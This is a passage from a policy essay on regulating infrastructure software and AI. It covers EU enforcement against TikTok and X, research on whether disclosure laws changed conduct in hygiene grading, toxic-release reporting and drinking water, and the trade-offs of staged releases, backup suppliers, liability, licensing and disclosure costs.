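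In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos. The Digital Services Act required a risk assessment before launch, and the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce it. When TikTok missed the deadline, the Commission opened proceedings and said it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently.

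The case against X took much longer. The Commission opened it in December 2023, published preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for three breaches of transparency rules. X sold its blue "verified" checkmark to people whose identity it had not meaningfully checked. Its public database of advertisements lacked basic information, such as who had paid for them. X also obstructed researchers, partly through terms of service that barred them from scraping public data. The decision did not settle whether X's recommendation algorithm did any harm.

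In February 2026, X asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. By then the American government had barred five Europeans from the country: Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Act, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. The Commission nevertheless widened its investigation of X's recommendation algorithm in January 2026 and opened another into X's chatbot, Grok.

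Christoph argues that the early proceedings made platforms take the Act more seriously, but offers no measurements. The TikTok case supports the claim, though TikTok was dealing with a minor product that it had only just launched and could easily give up. X was defending much of its business. A regulator of infrastructure software should expect resistance like X's whenever it asks a vendor to change how its main product works, and shouldn't rely on a process that takes two years to establish that the vendor withheld information.

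### When disclosure has changed conduct in other fields

Researchers have measured the effects of disclosure laws for decades, and restaurant hygiene grading is probably the best-known example. In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants an A, B or C grade to display in the window. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. In a 2003 paper, they found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%.

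The last result did not hold up when Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader repeated the analysis in 2019 with more hospital records and new data on reported illnesses. They pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. They also found the same apparent effect when they applied the same method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The rise in inspection scores is also weak evidence, because an inspector may hesitate to leave a restaurant one point short of an A.

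Toxic chemicals provide a second example. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of certain chemicals they release, and the government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell by almost half within about a decade. James Hamilton found that companies on the list lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the first figures came out, in June 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares had fallen most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

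That is good evidence that publicity can put pressure on a company, but the size of the improvement is doubtful because factories estimate their own releases. When Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with government air monitors, they found that large reported reductions did not always match what the monitors measured. Lori Bennear found another problem in Massachusetts, where a factory could stop reporting a chemical once it used slightly less than the reporting threshold. She calculated that this might explain up to 40% of the apparent decline. Developers could likewise stay just under an AI law's computing threshold.

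A third example, drinking water, is closer to infrastructure. From 1998, American water suppliers had to report any breaches of drinking-water standards to their customers, and the larger ones had to mail the report to every household. Bennear and Sheila Olmstead followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Those that had to mail their reports cut violations by 30% to 44%, and more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Households couldn't switch to another water company, so managers were presumably responding to complaints and embarrassment. They also had a clear standard to meet and a regulator who already enforced it. A frontier developer that publishes its own safety framework has much more say over what counts as a violation.

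Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, the best-known critics of mandatory disclosure, argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that it routinely fails because it asks ordinary people to study complicated information before decisions they rarely make and would rather not think about. Each new disclosure also competes with all the others for attention. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 people who visited the websites of 90 software companies, and found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement.

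This objection is very strong against a law that expects hospital patients to read a vendor's test records. It is weaker against disclosure to a regulator, whose staff are paid to read such records and see the same kind of document many times, though overload can affect them too. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that legislators like disclosure laws of every kind because they look like action, cost the government little and offend hardly anyone.

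### Measures that limit the damage directly

Requiring vendors to release updates in stages works even if nobody finds the fault beforehand. The regulator still has to check that vendors comply, but it doesn't have to read the code, predict the failure or persuade anyone that the failure is likely. This avoids several of the steps where disclosure can fail.

Arranging spare suppliers is harder than it sounds. Suppose again that there are twenty banks, and that each provider is down on 1% of days, independently of the others. The table shows the probability of a large outage on a given day if the banks split equally among one, two or four providers.

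| Providers | Banks on each | At least ten banks down | All twenty down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 10 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.06% | 0.000001% |

Moving from one provider to two makes an outage at ten or more banks almost twice as likely, because either provider can now cause one. It also makes an outage at all twenty a hundred times less likely. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is for twenty banks to be down than ten. The average bank is down just as often in all three cases.

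A bank can reduce its own downtime by keeping a second provider on standby. If the switch works nine times out of ten, the bank is down on about 0.11% of days:

0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011

The calculation fails if both providers use the same faulty component, or if all twenty banks switch to the same standby at once and overload it. Regulators therefore need the supplier registers and component lists described earlier to tell whether a standby supplier could take over in an outage.

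Supervisors may also lack the power to require such changes. DORA lets the lead overseer fine a critical provider for withholding information, but not for ignoring a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can tell banks to suspend or stop using the provider, which is a drastic step if a bank has no alternative.

Liability gives vendors, who know where to look, a reason to find their own faults. It works less well for systemic failures, because the damage can exceed what a vendor can pay. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the 500 largest American companies $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike's revenue in its last full financial year before the outage was about $3.1 billion. A vendor that cannot pay for the worst accidents has too little reason to prevent them, and many contracts also cap what it owes.

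Europe's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a maker refuses to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective. But only individuals can claim, and only for harms such as injury, damaged property or lost data. If a hospital's computers crashed, a patient injured as a result could sue the vendor, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover the money it lost.

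Licensing is the strictest option, since a company may not sell its product until an authority has approved it. The authority could then find a danger before anyone depends on the product. But licensing suits products that stay the same. Microsoft's certification of CrowdStrike's sensor, for example, did not cover later rule files. Licensing may also drive out small suppliers that can't afford the process, leaving more organisations dependent on the few that remain. A legislature that does license infrastructure software would do better to require approval of the vendor's release process than of each release.

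### Whether disclosure should come first

Supporters of starting with disclosure can point out that all these measures need information. A legislature that doesn't know what vendors send out may, for example, overlook configuration files in a rule on staged releases. A disclosure rule that turns out to be misguided is also easier to reverse than a licensing system. The "trust but verify" approach behind California's law follows much the same reasoning.

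Governments may require disclosure and then never act on what they learn. A government with a transparency law can point to it whenever people demand action. California passed SB 53 after its governor had vetoed a broader bill, which could mean that disclosure took the place of stronger rules, or that stronger rules could not have passed. Disclosure may also make companies less careful. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Advisers who earned more if the guess was too high suggested about $20 on average when their conflict of interest was secret, and about $24 when they had to disclose it. The guessers allowed for the bias, but not by enough. Advising on a jar of coins is very different from running a cloud company, but the result is a reason to doubt that admitting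 a risk makes a company more careful.

Disclosure may also cost more than it saves. Suppose 500 vendors each spend €200,000 a year on filings, or €100 million in all, and a €5 billion failure happens once every ten years, an average loss of €500 million a year. The filings must reduce that loss by at least 20% to cover their cost. With the probabilities at the start of this section, they reduce it by 16%, or €80 million, so society loses €20 million a year. If the regulator hires enough competent readers, the reduction rises to 32%, or €160 million, and the scheme covers its costs if the readers cost no more than €60 million a year.

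These numbers are invented, but they suggest where to spend additional money. They also weaken the argument for always waiting for disclosures before regulating further. Regulators already know enough about staged releases to require them, with exceptions that vendors must justify, and waiting for several years of filings would leave customers exposed to a well-understood danger. Licensing AI models is different because there is no agreement yet on what evidence would show that a model is safe, and disclosed test results would help settle that.

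The law could make it harder for disclosure to become an end in itself by requiring the regulator to report each year which filings it read, what follow-up questions it asked and what companies changed as a result. If nobody has used a field in the filings in three years, the legislature should delete it.
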